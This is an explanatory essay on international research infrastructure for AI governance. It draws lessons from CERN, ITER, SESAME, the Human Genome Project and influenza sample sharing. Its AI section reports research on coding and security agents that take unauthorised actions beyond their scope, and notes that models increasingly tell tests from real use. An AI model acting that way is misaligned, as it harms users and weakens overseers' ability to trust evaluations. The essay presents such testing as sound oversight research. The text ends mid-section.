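# Why internationally coordinated research infrastructure is hard to build for AI governance

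## What shared research infrastructure is and why AI governance needs it

Research infrastructure is the equipment, data and services that many research teams share, usually because no single team could afford them. Examples include particle accelerators and databases of gene sequences. In *What are Research Infrastructures?*, the European Commission includes scientific instruments, archives, computing systems and communication networks, whether they occupy one site, are spread over several or exist only online. It also expects outside users to have access, so a company's data centre qualifies only if researchers from elsewhere can work on it, even though its machines may be better than any university's.

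AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions governments use to try to steer how companies and others develop and use artificial intelligence. It depends on research, because a government that wants to restrict a dangerous capability must first find out whether a system has it. A few companies own much of what this research requires. Most of the leading ones work in the United States and China, as Chatham House, a London policy institute, noted in an essay on whether AI needs an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Researchers elsewhere, and many in those two countries, have to ask the companies for access.

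An international research capacity would need six inputs: machines, models, data, staff, money and legal permission. The Commission's list covers facilities and leaves out the last three, but a project that lacks any one of them can fail. For example, a data centre is of little use to a team whose government forbids it to receive the model. Along with data centres and laboratories, Chatham House also includes a lasting source of funds and people who can manage relations with companies and states.

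### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input (a question, a picture, a piece of code) into an output. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires its general knowledge over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower datasets and with rewards for good outputs, which takes less computing and more human labour. Developers then add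 other software, such as content filters or a web browser. An AI agent is a system of this kind that can use such tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no supervision.

Running the finished model is called inference. One answer takes only a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the newer "reasoning" models cost more to run because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

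Training and running AI models both use compute, the processing capacity of chips and the data centres around them. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it can perform per second. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

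Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal activity, retrain it or remove its safeguards. For this reason, the companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves and let customers send inputs over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it afterwards. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper that compares possible international bodies, notes that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

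### Testing, safety research and the assessment of evidence

A shared body could do three jobs with these inputs. It could test models by setting them tasks and recording what they do. It could research how to make models safe, for instance by looking for training methods that reduce dangerous behaviour. It could also assess the evidence others have published and tell governments which findings are solid.

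Assessment requires experts' time but hardly any machines. More than 100 experts contributed to the review by Bengio and colleagues, which synthesizes work published before December 2025 and contains no policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) assesses evidence for UN member states. But assessors can only weigh published research. Bengio and colleagues reported that policymakers and the public know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally.

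Testing a model requires at least a way to send it inputs. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, API access is enough for researchers to design tests and try to provoke bad behaviour. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, although an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and research its risks, already cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

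These jobs are separate from regulation. A test might show that a model went beyond its instructions in 4 runs out of 100. It is up to a legislature or regulator to decide whether 4 is too many and what should happen to the company. Chatham House likewise expects a joint institute to complement national regulation rather than replace it.

The boundary is less clear for testing than for the other two jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* places evaluation under research when the aim is to understand a system, and under compliance monitoring when a certificate or licence depends on the outcome. The same test could serve either purpose, so a company might hesitate to open its model to researchers if it expects an inspector to see their results.

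### One research question and the six inputs

Suppose a company abroad releases a new model that can work as an agent on its users' computers. A university team in a country without an AI company wants to know whether the model does only what its user authorised. For example, if the user asks it to repair one program, the team wants to know whether it also deletes files or contacts other machines.

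Two papers examine versions of this question. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) deals with harmless programming tasks. Users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to infer them, and it can finish the job correctly while doing damage that nobody authorized. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 computer-security tasks, each in two versions. One version sets no scope and measures whether the model is capable of reaching the goal. The other sets a scope in plain language that the agent would have to break to reach the goal, and measures whether the model respects it. Without the first version, researchers could mistake a model too weak to reach the goal for one that respects the scope.

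The university team first needs access to the model. If the company sells access, the team can send the model tasks as any customer would and count the violations. To explain the violations, the team would also want the weights, which the company holds. The team could study an open-weight model instead, but the findings might not hold for the frontier model that people are using.

Every run needs an isolated computer environment in which the agent can act without harming anyone, and the team has to repeat each task because a model can respond differently to the same input. A university can probably manage this if the model runs on the company's chips. The team needs far more computing power if it obtains the weights of a large model and has to run it in-house. The environment also has to keep thorough records. According to *Overeager Coding Agents*, a test is valid only if the researchers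 log every channel through which the agent could step out of scope, because any action they miss will be left out of the verdict.

The team can write some of the data itself, namely the test tasks, but the wording needs care. *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that spelling out the authorised scope in a prompt changes what the test measures, because the agent no longer has to infer the boundary and only has to match its actions to the text. Caldwell and Harley do spell out the scope, which makes sense in their setting, where a security tester works for a client within an agreed boundary. The two designs test different things, so a team would learn very little by comparing their scores.

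The company holds other data that the team cannot get. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in the laboratory may not do so elsewhere. Records of what the model did for real users would help to show whether it does. The training data would show whether the model had already been trained on the test tasks.

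The team also needs staff who can build the environments, read the logs and decide borderline cases. Caldwell and Harley use another AI system for part of the work on borderline cases. It estimates whether an out-of-scope action occurred in runs that do not pass the automatic check, and someone then has to check its estimates. AI companies want people with the same skills. Chatham House warns that a public institute would need incentives that can compete with private industry, and a university in a smaller country would have much the same difficulty.

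Funding would most likely come from a national research council, and the amount is hard to set in advance. *Overeager Coding Agents* compares models inside four agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and permissions) and finds detectable differences between models in three of them, the largest being 15.9 percentage points. The framework's rules on what an agent may do without asking also affect the outcome. A result for one model in one framework is therefore weak evidence about other combinations, and testing each one adds to the cost. A model could easily fall behind the frontier before a slow grant round ends.

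Researchers need legal permission from the company, whose terms of use have to allow the tests, some of which will resemble attacks. They also have to follow government rules, which matter most if the team has foreign partners. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), academics who work with colleagues in a rival country typically have to assess whether others could misuse the results, look into partners' military links, check people and institutions against sanctions lists, and consult export-control lists, which cover items such as encryption software.

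### Why countries might do this together, and why some would not

Teams in dozens of countries could each go through these steps, most of them negotiating with the same few companies. Avoiding duplicated effort is one of the Commission's stated aims for research infrastructure in general. In AI testing, one well-built set of environments and logging tools could serve every team, and common methods would let one country build on another's tests. Some of the work also benefits when several countries take part. Models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that thorough testing across languages requires a wide range of linguistic and cultural expertise.

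A familiar argument for shared research infrastructure is that it spreads the cost. Bucknall and colleagues observe that even rivals pool resources when a technology costs more than any of them can pay alone, and they suggest that states which want to do safety research together may have to build and maintain a shared computing cluster. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* adds that safety is a public good, so it tends to attract too little funding. A method that makes models safer also benefits countries that didn't pay for it, so each country has a reason to wait for others to fund the work.

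The argument most specific to governance is about trust. A government may doubt what a foreign company reports about its own model, and may doubt a rival government's institute just as much. Bucknall and colleagues argue that if several states develop a verification method together, each has more reason to believe the results and to use the method. They see a similar benefit in a shared cluster. Joint work does not guarantee trust, because a partner could use its position to insert a hidden flaw. The members would need ways to look for one.

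One argument for leaving the work with companies is that safety research may go best beside the people who build the models, because researchers there understand how a system was developed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and Chatham House both raise this possibility. A new institute might draw scarce specialists away from companies, though the 2023 paper suggests dual appointments as a remedy. Companies also already have the weights and records that the university team lacked. But they have a stake in the results. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that the pace of development can push them to put speed before risk management. Even if a company tests its own model very well, outsiders may be unable to confirm that it did.

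National institutes appeal to governments mainly because they can keep secrets. To estimate whether a model could help someone attack a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. A partner could also use shared machines for harm. For these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on infrastructure and evaluations than on verification methods or written protocols, though they do not conclude that states should avoid these areas. How sensitive a test is depends on its subject. The university team's question is fairly safe to share while it concerns ordinary programming tasks. It is more sensitive in Caldwell and Harley's version, where the agent tries to break into a network, and some governments would probably want to run that version domestically.

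## What shared machines achieved in physics and fusion

European governments had to choose between national and joint laboratories after 1945, when particle physics was becoming too expensive for any one of them. Particle physicists accelerate particles such as protons to nearly the speed of light, collide them and record what comes out. Producing heavier particles takes higher energies, which require larger machines. The United States was building such machines, while Europe had lost many physicists to emigration and its governments were paying for reconstruction. Europeans who wanted to work at the highest energies therefore usually had to go to America.

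The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the message and the texts that followed, including a 1950 resolution of UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), a 1952 agreement on a provisional council of European states to plan the laboratory, and the July 1953 convention that founded the laboratory. Twelve states signed the convention, according to CERN.

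### The rules CERN's members agreed on

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) could take effect only once seven states had ratified it. The seven had to include Switzerland, the host, and together account for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. This protected early signatories from paying for a laboratory that the larger countries had dropped. The Convention entered into force in September 1954.

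The CERN Convention limits the organization to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars work for military requirements, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Both the ban and the duty to publish were in the original text (FCDO, 1960). The duty to publish makes CERN a poor place for weapons work, and the ban lets it publish without alarming its members. A member state may still withhold information if it believes that sharing it would harm its security. The convention also bars staff from taking instructions from any government.

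Members pay according to what they earn. The Convention bases each state's share on its average net national income over the three latest years with statistics. Net national income is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year after an allowance for the wear on buildings and machines. If Yᵢ is that average for state i, then before any adjustment

share of state i = Yᵢ ÷ (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)

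where n is the number of members. For CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, officials took incomes from 2007 to 2009 and converted them into Swiss francs. They had no such figures for Bulgaria and Romania, so they used 72.3 per cent of each country's gross domestic product as an estimate. The Council, in which all member states sit, may cap any state's share and may lower the share of a state with a low income per person.

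CERN's 25 member states owe 1,232 million Swiss francs (CHF) for 2026, according to its *Member States' Contributions*. Germany pays the most, with 20.4 per cent or CHF 252 million. The United Kingdom pays 15.1 per cent, France 13.0 per cent and Italy 9.6 per cent. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, about CHF 2 million. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), members' contributions made up about 85 per cent of its revenue of CHF 1,438 million in 2025. CERN spent CHF 1,398 million that year.

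The rules also cover states that join late or cannot pay. A new member makes a special contribution towards equipment that the others have already bought. Slovenia, which became the 25th member in June 2025, paid CHF 4.1 million in cash and in kind, or 1.25 times its full annual contribution (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*). CERN waived all of Ukraine's contribution for 2026 and divided the shortfall among the members in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026).

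Each state has one vote in the Council, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. A simple majority settles most questions. The budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, a new research programme needs two-thirds of all members, and the admission of a new member needs unanimity. The large contributors have more weight in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. To recommend the 2025 progress report, for example, the committee needed both a simple majority of states and the support of states that pay at least 51 per cent of contributions. On the 2026 scale, the four largest contributors together pay 58 per cent, so they could block such a recommendation even if the other 21 states supported it. The three largest pay 48.5 per cent, which is not enough to block one.

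Two provisions make the income steadier. No state could withdraw in the Convention's first seven years, and a state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous year combined. Since the 1971 amendments, members have paid only for the programmes they join, but they must join at least one in the basic programme.

Governments also often expect a fair return, meaning that their country's firms and researchers receive roughly what the country pays in. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines the return coefficient for supply contracts as a state's share of the contracts' total value divided by its share of the budget. A state that pays 10 per cent of the budget and whose firms win 8 per cent of the contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.8, and CERN classes any state below 1 as poorly balanced. CERN met its target for industrial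 return in 2025 for the second year running, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. It still places the orders itself, which is important for the comparison with ITER below.

### How outside teams get time on the machines

CERN has about 3,700 employees, but most of the scientists who use its machines work for other institutions. CERN puts the number of these users at more than 12,400, from over 80 countries. They don't have to come from countries that pay for membership. At the end of 2024, CERN had 2,101 users from institutes in the United States, more than from any member state, and 472 from China (CERN, 2025). About a third of all users came from countries that were neither members nor associate members (a lesser status with smaller contributions).

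CERN's procedure for approving experiments is almost as old as the laboratory. According to CERN, an advisory committee on how visiting teams should use the accelerators first met in August 1957, with seven representatives of the visitors and ten staff. CERN (2000) sets out the procedure in its general conditions for experiments, which it has since revised. Several universities or institutes form a collaboration and submit a written proposal to a committee of scientists for that type of experiment. The committee considers the proposal's scientific interest, its technical feasibility, and whether CERN has the resources. It then makes a recommendation to CERN's *Research Board*, which decides and also sets the accelerator schedules. The Director-General must also approve the experiment.

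The partners then sign a memorandum that lists who will build, pay for and maintain each part. CERN supplies the particle beam, floor space, basic services and an allotment of computing free of charge. The institutes build and operate the detector, the apparatus that records the collisions. They normally keep ownership of the parts they bring, and must remove them after the experiment. CERN's members therefore pay for the accelerator, and the institutes' own funders pay for much of the equipment around it.

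Beam time is still scarce. According to draft minutes from CERN (2009), representatives of the experiments needed arbitration that April to settle each experiment's share of the protons, and all the users wanted more for the following year. Short tests are easier to get approved, because CERN's rules for 2011 required a scientific committee's approval only for requests above 14 days a year at one accelerator and 7 days at a larger one.

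### What the machines made possible

CERN's first major discovery concerned the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In every weak process physicists had seen by the early 1970s, particles exchanged electric charge. A new theory that joined the weak force to electromagnetism predicted that there were also processes without such an exchange, called neutral currents. Neutrinos were a good probe because they interact almost only through the weak force, but for the same reason nearly all of them pass straight through matter. The experiment therefore needed an intense neutrino beam and a large, dense target. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, the main accelerator named in the Convention, supplied the protons used to make the beam. A French laboratory built the target, Gargamelle, a tank of heavy liquid in which charged particles left trails of bubbles. In 1973 the collaboration reported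 collisions in which a neutrino had struck something in the tank and left without changing into a charged particle.

The same theory predicted that two kinds of heavy particle, the W and the Z, carry the weak force. Each has more than 80 times the mass of a proton, and no accelerator at the time could produce them. CERN's members had paid for a newer ring, the Super Proton Synchrotron, to fire protons at stationary targets. Much of the energy in such a collision goes into moving the debris forward, so physicists at CERN converted the ring to collide protons head on with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts. They first collected enough antiprotons in a narrow beam, using a technique Simon van der Meer had devised at CERN to correct the particles' stray motion. Two experiments found the W and the Z in 1983. The member states had not planned this use when they approved the ring, and the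 discovery would probably have been harder to make if each state had owned a separate piece of the machine.

The Higgs boson took much longer to find. Physicists had predicted it in 1964 as part of the explanation of why other particles have mass. CERN produced it in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose ring lies in a 27-kilometre tunnel dug in the 1980s for an earlier collider. Only about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so the search needed high energy, an enormous number of collisions and enough computing to sort them. Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, built detectors of different design on the same ring so that each could check the other's findings, and they announced matching results in July 2012. In 2025 ATLAS found evidence that a Higgs boson occasionally decays into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron. The LHC's four largest experiments submitted 253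 papers that year.

The World Wide Web is CERN's best-known product outside physics, and it did not need an accelerator. Tim Berners-Lee developed it there to help scientists share information, according to *CERN Timeline* on the teaching site LHC Closer. CERN's users were spread across many countries and their computers did not work well together, so the laboratory had trouble sharing information earlier than most organisations did. In 1993 CERN made the software free for anyone to use. The Web is some evidence of what large international communities can produce, but it is weak evidence for buying a large machine, since nobody could have planned for it.

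It is also hard to know what physicists would have found without CERN. American laboratories were pursuing several of the same questions, and Fermilab found the top quark in 1995. Someone else would probably have found the W and Z bosons eventually. There is a stronger case that European states that could not have built these machines alone gained a laboratory at the front of the field and kept it there for decades.

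### ITER and the cost of dividing construction

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has a larger membership by population and a much worse record. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. ITER is designed to heat a gas of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, until it becomes a plasma, while magnets hold it away from the walls of a ring-shaped vessel. The project aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish plasma-physics institute IFPiLM. ITER would not generate electricity.

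Physics World reports that the project dates from 1985 and that its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the other six about 9 per cent each. Around nine-tenths of these contributions are in kind, meaning that members supply finished components instead of cash. Each member has an agency that orders its components, mostly from domestic firms. Members wanted this arrangement partly so that their industries would learn how to build fusion reactors, which might be very valuable one day.

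Several ITER members often make parts of the same component. European and Korean companies build the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, which workers in France have to weld into one ring. European and Japanese companies make the large D-shaped magnets around it, with superconducting cable from six of the seven members. If CERN finds a fault in an accelerator part, it can go to the supplier it has a contract with. ITER's central organisation is responsible for design and assembly, but a member's agency usually holds the contract. A design change may require a new agreement with that agency, which has to renegotiate with its supplier. If the change affects the neighbouring part, another agency has to do the same.

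ITER has revised its plans repeatedly. Its baseline is the agreed scope, schedule and cost used to measure progress (ITER, 2024). The project was originally expected to cost about $5 billion and begin testing in 2020, but by 2024 its budget exceeded $22 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Costs Jump at World’s Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project With Delays*. The 2016 baseline moved first plasma to 2025. The 2024 baseline dropped the first-plasma test, scheduled research to start in 2034 and added €5 billion to the cost, as Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports.

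| Plan | First operation | Operation with deuterium and tritium | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, as given by Energy Connects | 2020 | Not given | About $5 billion |
| 2016 baseline | 2025, a brief test | 2035 | Not given |
| 2024 baseline | 2034, start of research | 2039 | €5 billion more |

The change from 2025 to 2034 makes the delay look somewhat worse than it is. Barabaschi (2024), the project's director-general, described the old first plasma in his press conference slides, *The ITER Project*, as a brief, low-energy test of minimal scientific value, with four more stages of assembly to follow. Under the new plan, the machine will be more complete when it starts. The 2016 baseline had set operation with deuterium and tritium for 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, and the new plan delays it by four years. The ITER Council supported the overall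 approach in November 2024 (ITER, 2024), and by the council's 38th meeting the project was working to the new baseline, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

Some of this is clearly not due to divided procurement. World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* attributes the delay to the pandemic and to the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before. For example, workers had to replace all the cooling pipes, some 23 kilometres of them, on the thermal shields that protect the very cold magnets from heat, after inspectors found defects in late 2022. A single buyer could have received faulty pipes too. The sectors of the vacuum vessel are better evidence that dividing procurement contributed, because parts that have to fit together came from different makers. Nature (2024) reported that inconsistencies between components, along with corrosion, had led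 to considerable repairs. Dividing the work also means that more than one company has to learn how to make the same unfamiliar object.

In-kind payment also makes ITER's cost hard to determine. The members agree in advance on the value of each component, and the member that supplies it gets credit for that value whatever it spends. No single account records the members' total spending, so any figure for ITER's cost is partly an estimate.

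CERN also relies on in-kind contributions. Outside institutes build most of its detectors, and their work can run late. According to CERN's 2025 report, the schedules for the current upgrades of ATLAS and CMS remain "extremely challenging". But the accelerator has one owner with its own budget, and a late detector component need not stop the other experiments on the ring. ITER's vessel, by contrast, cannot hold a plasma until all nine sectors are in place. In-kind contributions therefore seem riskiest when the whole machine depends on each of them and the central organisation cannot compel delivery.

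### Cooperation between hostile states

SESAME, near Amman in Jordan, is a much smaller machine whose members are on far worse terms with each other. It is a synchrotron light source, in which electrons circulating in a ring give off intense light, mostly X-rays, that researchers use to examine proteins, materials and archaeological objects. Its founders modelled it on CERN, and UNESCO sponsored it. The project began with parts of an old machine that Germany donated. When SESAME opened in 2017, its members included Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Israel have no diplomatic relations, and neither do Cyprus and Turkey.

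Conflict still affected the project. Assassins killed two Iranian physicists with links to SESAME in 2010, and banking sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its contributions. The members were able to carry on partly because little was at stake. Dozens of light sources exist elsewhere, so using this one gives a country no strategic advantage, and outside donors paid for some of the equipment. SESAME shows that scientists from hostile states can share a machine, but not that their governments would share one that mattered to their security.

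CERN has long had users from rival countries. At the end of 2024 they included people from institutes in Israel (75) and Iran (18), and in India (158) and Pakistan (35). Russia is the important exception. At the end of 2017 CERN had 1,033 users from Russian institutes and 24 from Belarusian ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council decided to let its cooperation agreements with both countries run out, and cooperation ended in 2024. Neither country appears in the list of users for the end of that year. The break was not complete, because the list still includes 305 users from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow.

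Russia remained a member of ITER and delivered one of its large ring-shaped magnets after invading Ukraine. ITER and CERN probably treated Russia differently because ITER depended on it more. Russia was not a member of CERN, and the CERN Council could end the cooperation by letting an agreement expire. ITER needed components that Russian factories were already making, and replacing them would have taken more time and money. Dividing procurement among the members slowed ITER down, but it also made it harder for any member to leave or for the others to expel one.

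### The conditions for a successful shared machine

CERN's members had to pool their money because a collider works only when the whole machine is built. A state that could pay for only a tenth of the LHC could not do a tenth of the physics at home. SESAME's members were in a similar position on a smaller budget. Computing for AI is only partly like this. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working together, but a country can also buy a few hundred chips for smaller studies or tests. It therefore has less reason to put money into a common facility, and would lose less by withdrawing.

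CERN's competitors were other public laboratories, not companies, so physicists who wanted to use the best collider had to apply to a public laboratory. This is less true of fusion than it used to be, because private firms now hope to run their own reactors before ITER starts, and ITER has begun to share its technical knowledge with such firms. In AI, companies are already ahead, which is a problem for proposals to model a joint AI laboratory on CERN.

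The third condition is that the results have little immediate commercial or military value. CERN's members could agree to publish everything because a measurement of the Z particle gave none of them an advantage over the others in trade or war. The prospect of a fusion industry, though distant, led ITER's members to insist on making components at home. Research on advanced AI can have commercial or military uses within months. For instance, a method for testing whether a model can break into a computer network may also help someone make the model better at it.

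CERN has also had decades to recover its costs. The Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959, and experiments still used its beams in 2025. The 1980s tunnel now holds its second collider, which CERN expects to run in upgraded form from 2030 to 2041. Steady contributions let CERN spend more than its income during construction, and it ended 2025 with an accumulated budget deficit of CHF 220 million. Most AI hardware ages far faster than CERN's machines. If a council took ten years to agree on and build a computing centre, the chips it first planned to buy would be outdated before any researcher could use them.

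ITER meets several of these conditions about as well as CERN does. A fusion reactor of its size is indivisible, its members expect no early profit, and they have accepted a schedule of more than half a century. It is still late and over budget, so these conditions make a shared machine possible but don't ensure that it is built well. To get their accelerator built well, CERN's members gave one organisation the money and the authority to build it, and accepted that their own firms would not always get the contracts.

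## What shared data and joint assessment achieved in biology and climate science

Much international research doesn't need a shared machine. Laboratories in six countries sequenced the human genome on their own equipment, national laboratories send influenza viruses abroad for study, and the scientists who write climate assessments mostly work at their own desks. These projects were difficult in a way that CERN's founders hardly experienced, because somebody already held data or samples that others needed and often had good reasons to keep them.

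### How laboratories divided the human genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means reading the order of its four kinds of chemical base. The human genome has about 3.2 billion bases (Weitzman 2001, *The Human Genome Consortium paper*). American agencies began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. The planned budget was about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). Besides sequencing the human genome, the money had to cover chromosome maps, better sequencing technology and the genomes of five other organisms, including yeast and the mouse. The planners set aside 3 per cent for work on ethical, legal and social questions, and raised this to 5 per cent in 1992.

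The sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time. Laboratories therefore cut the DNA into overlapping fragments, grew copies of each fragment in bacteria and worked out where on the chromosome it belonged. They then read each fragment in short pieces and used software to join the pieces where they overlapped. This work is easy to divide and, unlike part of a collider, a tenth of the genome is already useful to anyone who studies the genes in it.

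About 20 groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and, from 1999, China took part in the Human Genome Project. Each centre announced on a public index which region it meant to sequence. Japanese teams, for example, contributed much of chromosomes 21 and 22. To keep centres from claiming large regions and sequencing them slowly while others stayed out, the participants agreed on limits in 1997. The Human Genome Organisation, an association of scientists, published these in its *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*. A claim had to cover at least a million bases and lasted a year at most. A centre's total claims could not exceed about three times the number of bases it had released in the preceding year.

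Funding for the human sequencing came from far fewer sources than the sequence itself. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the work.

### What the Bermuda Principles required

In February 1996, when 99 per cent of the human genome had yet to be sequenced, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda at the Wellcome Trust's invitation. They agreed that all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be in the public domain. Centres were to release stretches of sequence as soon as possible, and some would release new stretches longer than 1,000 bases automatically each day. Centres were to submit finished sequence, with notes on what it contained, to the public databases immediately.

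This was very fast by the standards of the time. Most biologists released their data when a journal published their article, and an earlier rule from the project's American funders had allowed six months, according to NHGRI (2003), the genome institute of the NIH. In 1997 the participants raised the threshold for daily release to 2,000 bases. The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda* describes the funders' later rule as a limit of 24 hours.

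John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St. Louis, who had mapped and sequenced the genome of a tiny worm together, proposed the daily release of human genome data. Worm biologists in many countries already shared unpublished results to avoid doing the same work twice. Daily release helped human genome researchers avoid this too, and it let other laboratories catch errors early. It also kept the large centres from exploiting their own data before anyone else could see it. Daily release was also meant to prevent patents. Patent offices reject claims to things that are already public, so a published sequence was hard to patent if nobody yet knew what the gene did.

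The participants could put their data in existing public databases. Those in the United States, Europe and Japan had exchanged new sequences daily since the 1980s, so a sequence deposited in one soon appeared in all three.

Some scientists thought the daily-release rule unwise. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the meeting, argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a private non-profit institute, objected to imposing on every laboratory a practice that suited a few large ones. Sulston's answer was to keep unfinished sequence separate from finished sequence, so that users knew which they were getting. Many centres released data more slowly than the rule required, and in 1997 some still did so only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly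 an aspiration, and that the project's real need was for rapid release before publication.

### Why funders could enforce the rule

Most of the people in Bermuda had no authority to bind their governments or funders. The principles gained force when the Wellcome Trust made them a condition of its sequencing grants in 1996 and the NIH's genome centre did the same that April. A laboratory that withheld its sequence now risked losing the money to produce more. The NIH could not forbid patents, because the US Bayh-Dole Act lets researchers keep the patent rights to inventions they make with federal money. It could only call patents on raw sequence inappropriate and watch whether anyone applied for them, but its grantees seem to have complied.

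Releasing data daily meant giving up more outside the United States, because American law allowed an inventor to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, whereas in many other countries publication ended the chance at once. The German research ministry had promised industry an advantage by letting German laboratories keep their data confidential for up to six months and then giving a group of eight companies three months' privileged access. In March 1997 Francis Collins of the NIH and Aristides Patrinos of the US Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was by definition not part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. The ministry informally suspended the companies' access that month. By 1998 the German,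 French and Japanese funders had accepted daily release, at least formally, and China had to accept it before it could join.

The Americans and British could make this threat because they could have finished without Germany. If each of the six countries had paid a sixth of the cost, excluding one would have left part of the budget unfunded and part of the genome unsequenced, and the others might well have preferred a compromise. ITER's members were in roughly that position with Russia.

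### Competition from Celera

In 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome before the public project did. The company planned to sell subscriptions to its database, release data every three months and patent some genes. Sceptics of the public project said industry could do the work faster and more accurately, and for a time the project's survival was in doubt.

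In Bermuda, supporters of daily release had argued mostly that it would help coordination and quality. After Celera arrived, they also pointed out that scientists around the world were already using the public data, while nothing bound Celera to its promise of quarterly release. The public project also concentrated its work in the five largest and most technically advanced centres in 1999. Openness put the public laboratories at a disadvantage, because Celera could download their sequence and combine it with its own, but they could not do the same with Celera's.

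The two sides agreed to call the race a tie in 2000 and published separate drafts in February 2001. The public draft covered more than 90 per cent of the genome, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Publishes Sequence and Analysis* (2001). The consortium announced completion in 2003, two years ahead of the plan, although there were still gaps nobody could yet close. It had agreed to allow at most one error in 10,000 bases of finished sequence. Competition probably brought the date forward, but it is hard to say by how much, since Sulston and Waterston had believed before Celera existed that they could finish before 2005.

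Cook-Deegan et al. (2017) find that the Human Genome Project's open philosophy survived in later projects, but that its rule of unrestricted daily data release had to adapt to new constraints. Researchers can post a reference sequence online the same night, but usually not a patient's genome that is linked to a medical record.

### Why Indonesia withheld its influenza viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. National laboratories send samples to a few reference centres, which study them and prepare strains that manufacturers can use to make vaccine. For decades countries supplied the samples without asking for anything in return.

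Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. The virus had killed dozens of people there, and the government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had provided the virus for free but would have to buy the vaccine at a commercial price. In a pandemic it might get none, because richer countries had already reserved much of what factories could make. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a state has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory and may set terms for their use. Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including its own people, because a mutation that helped the virus spread between humans might go unnoticed.

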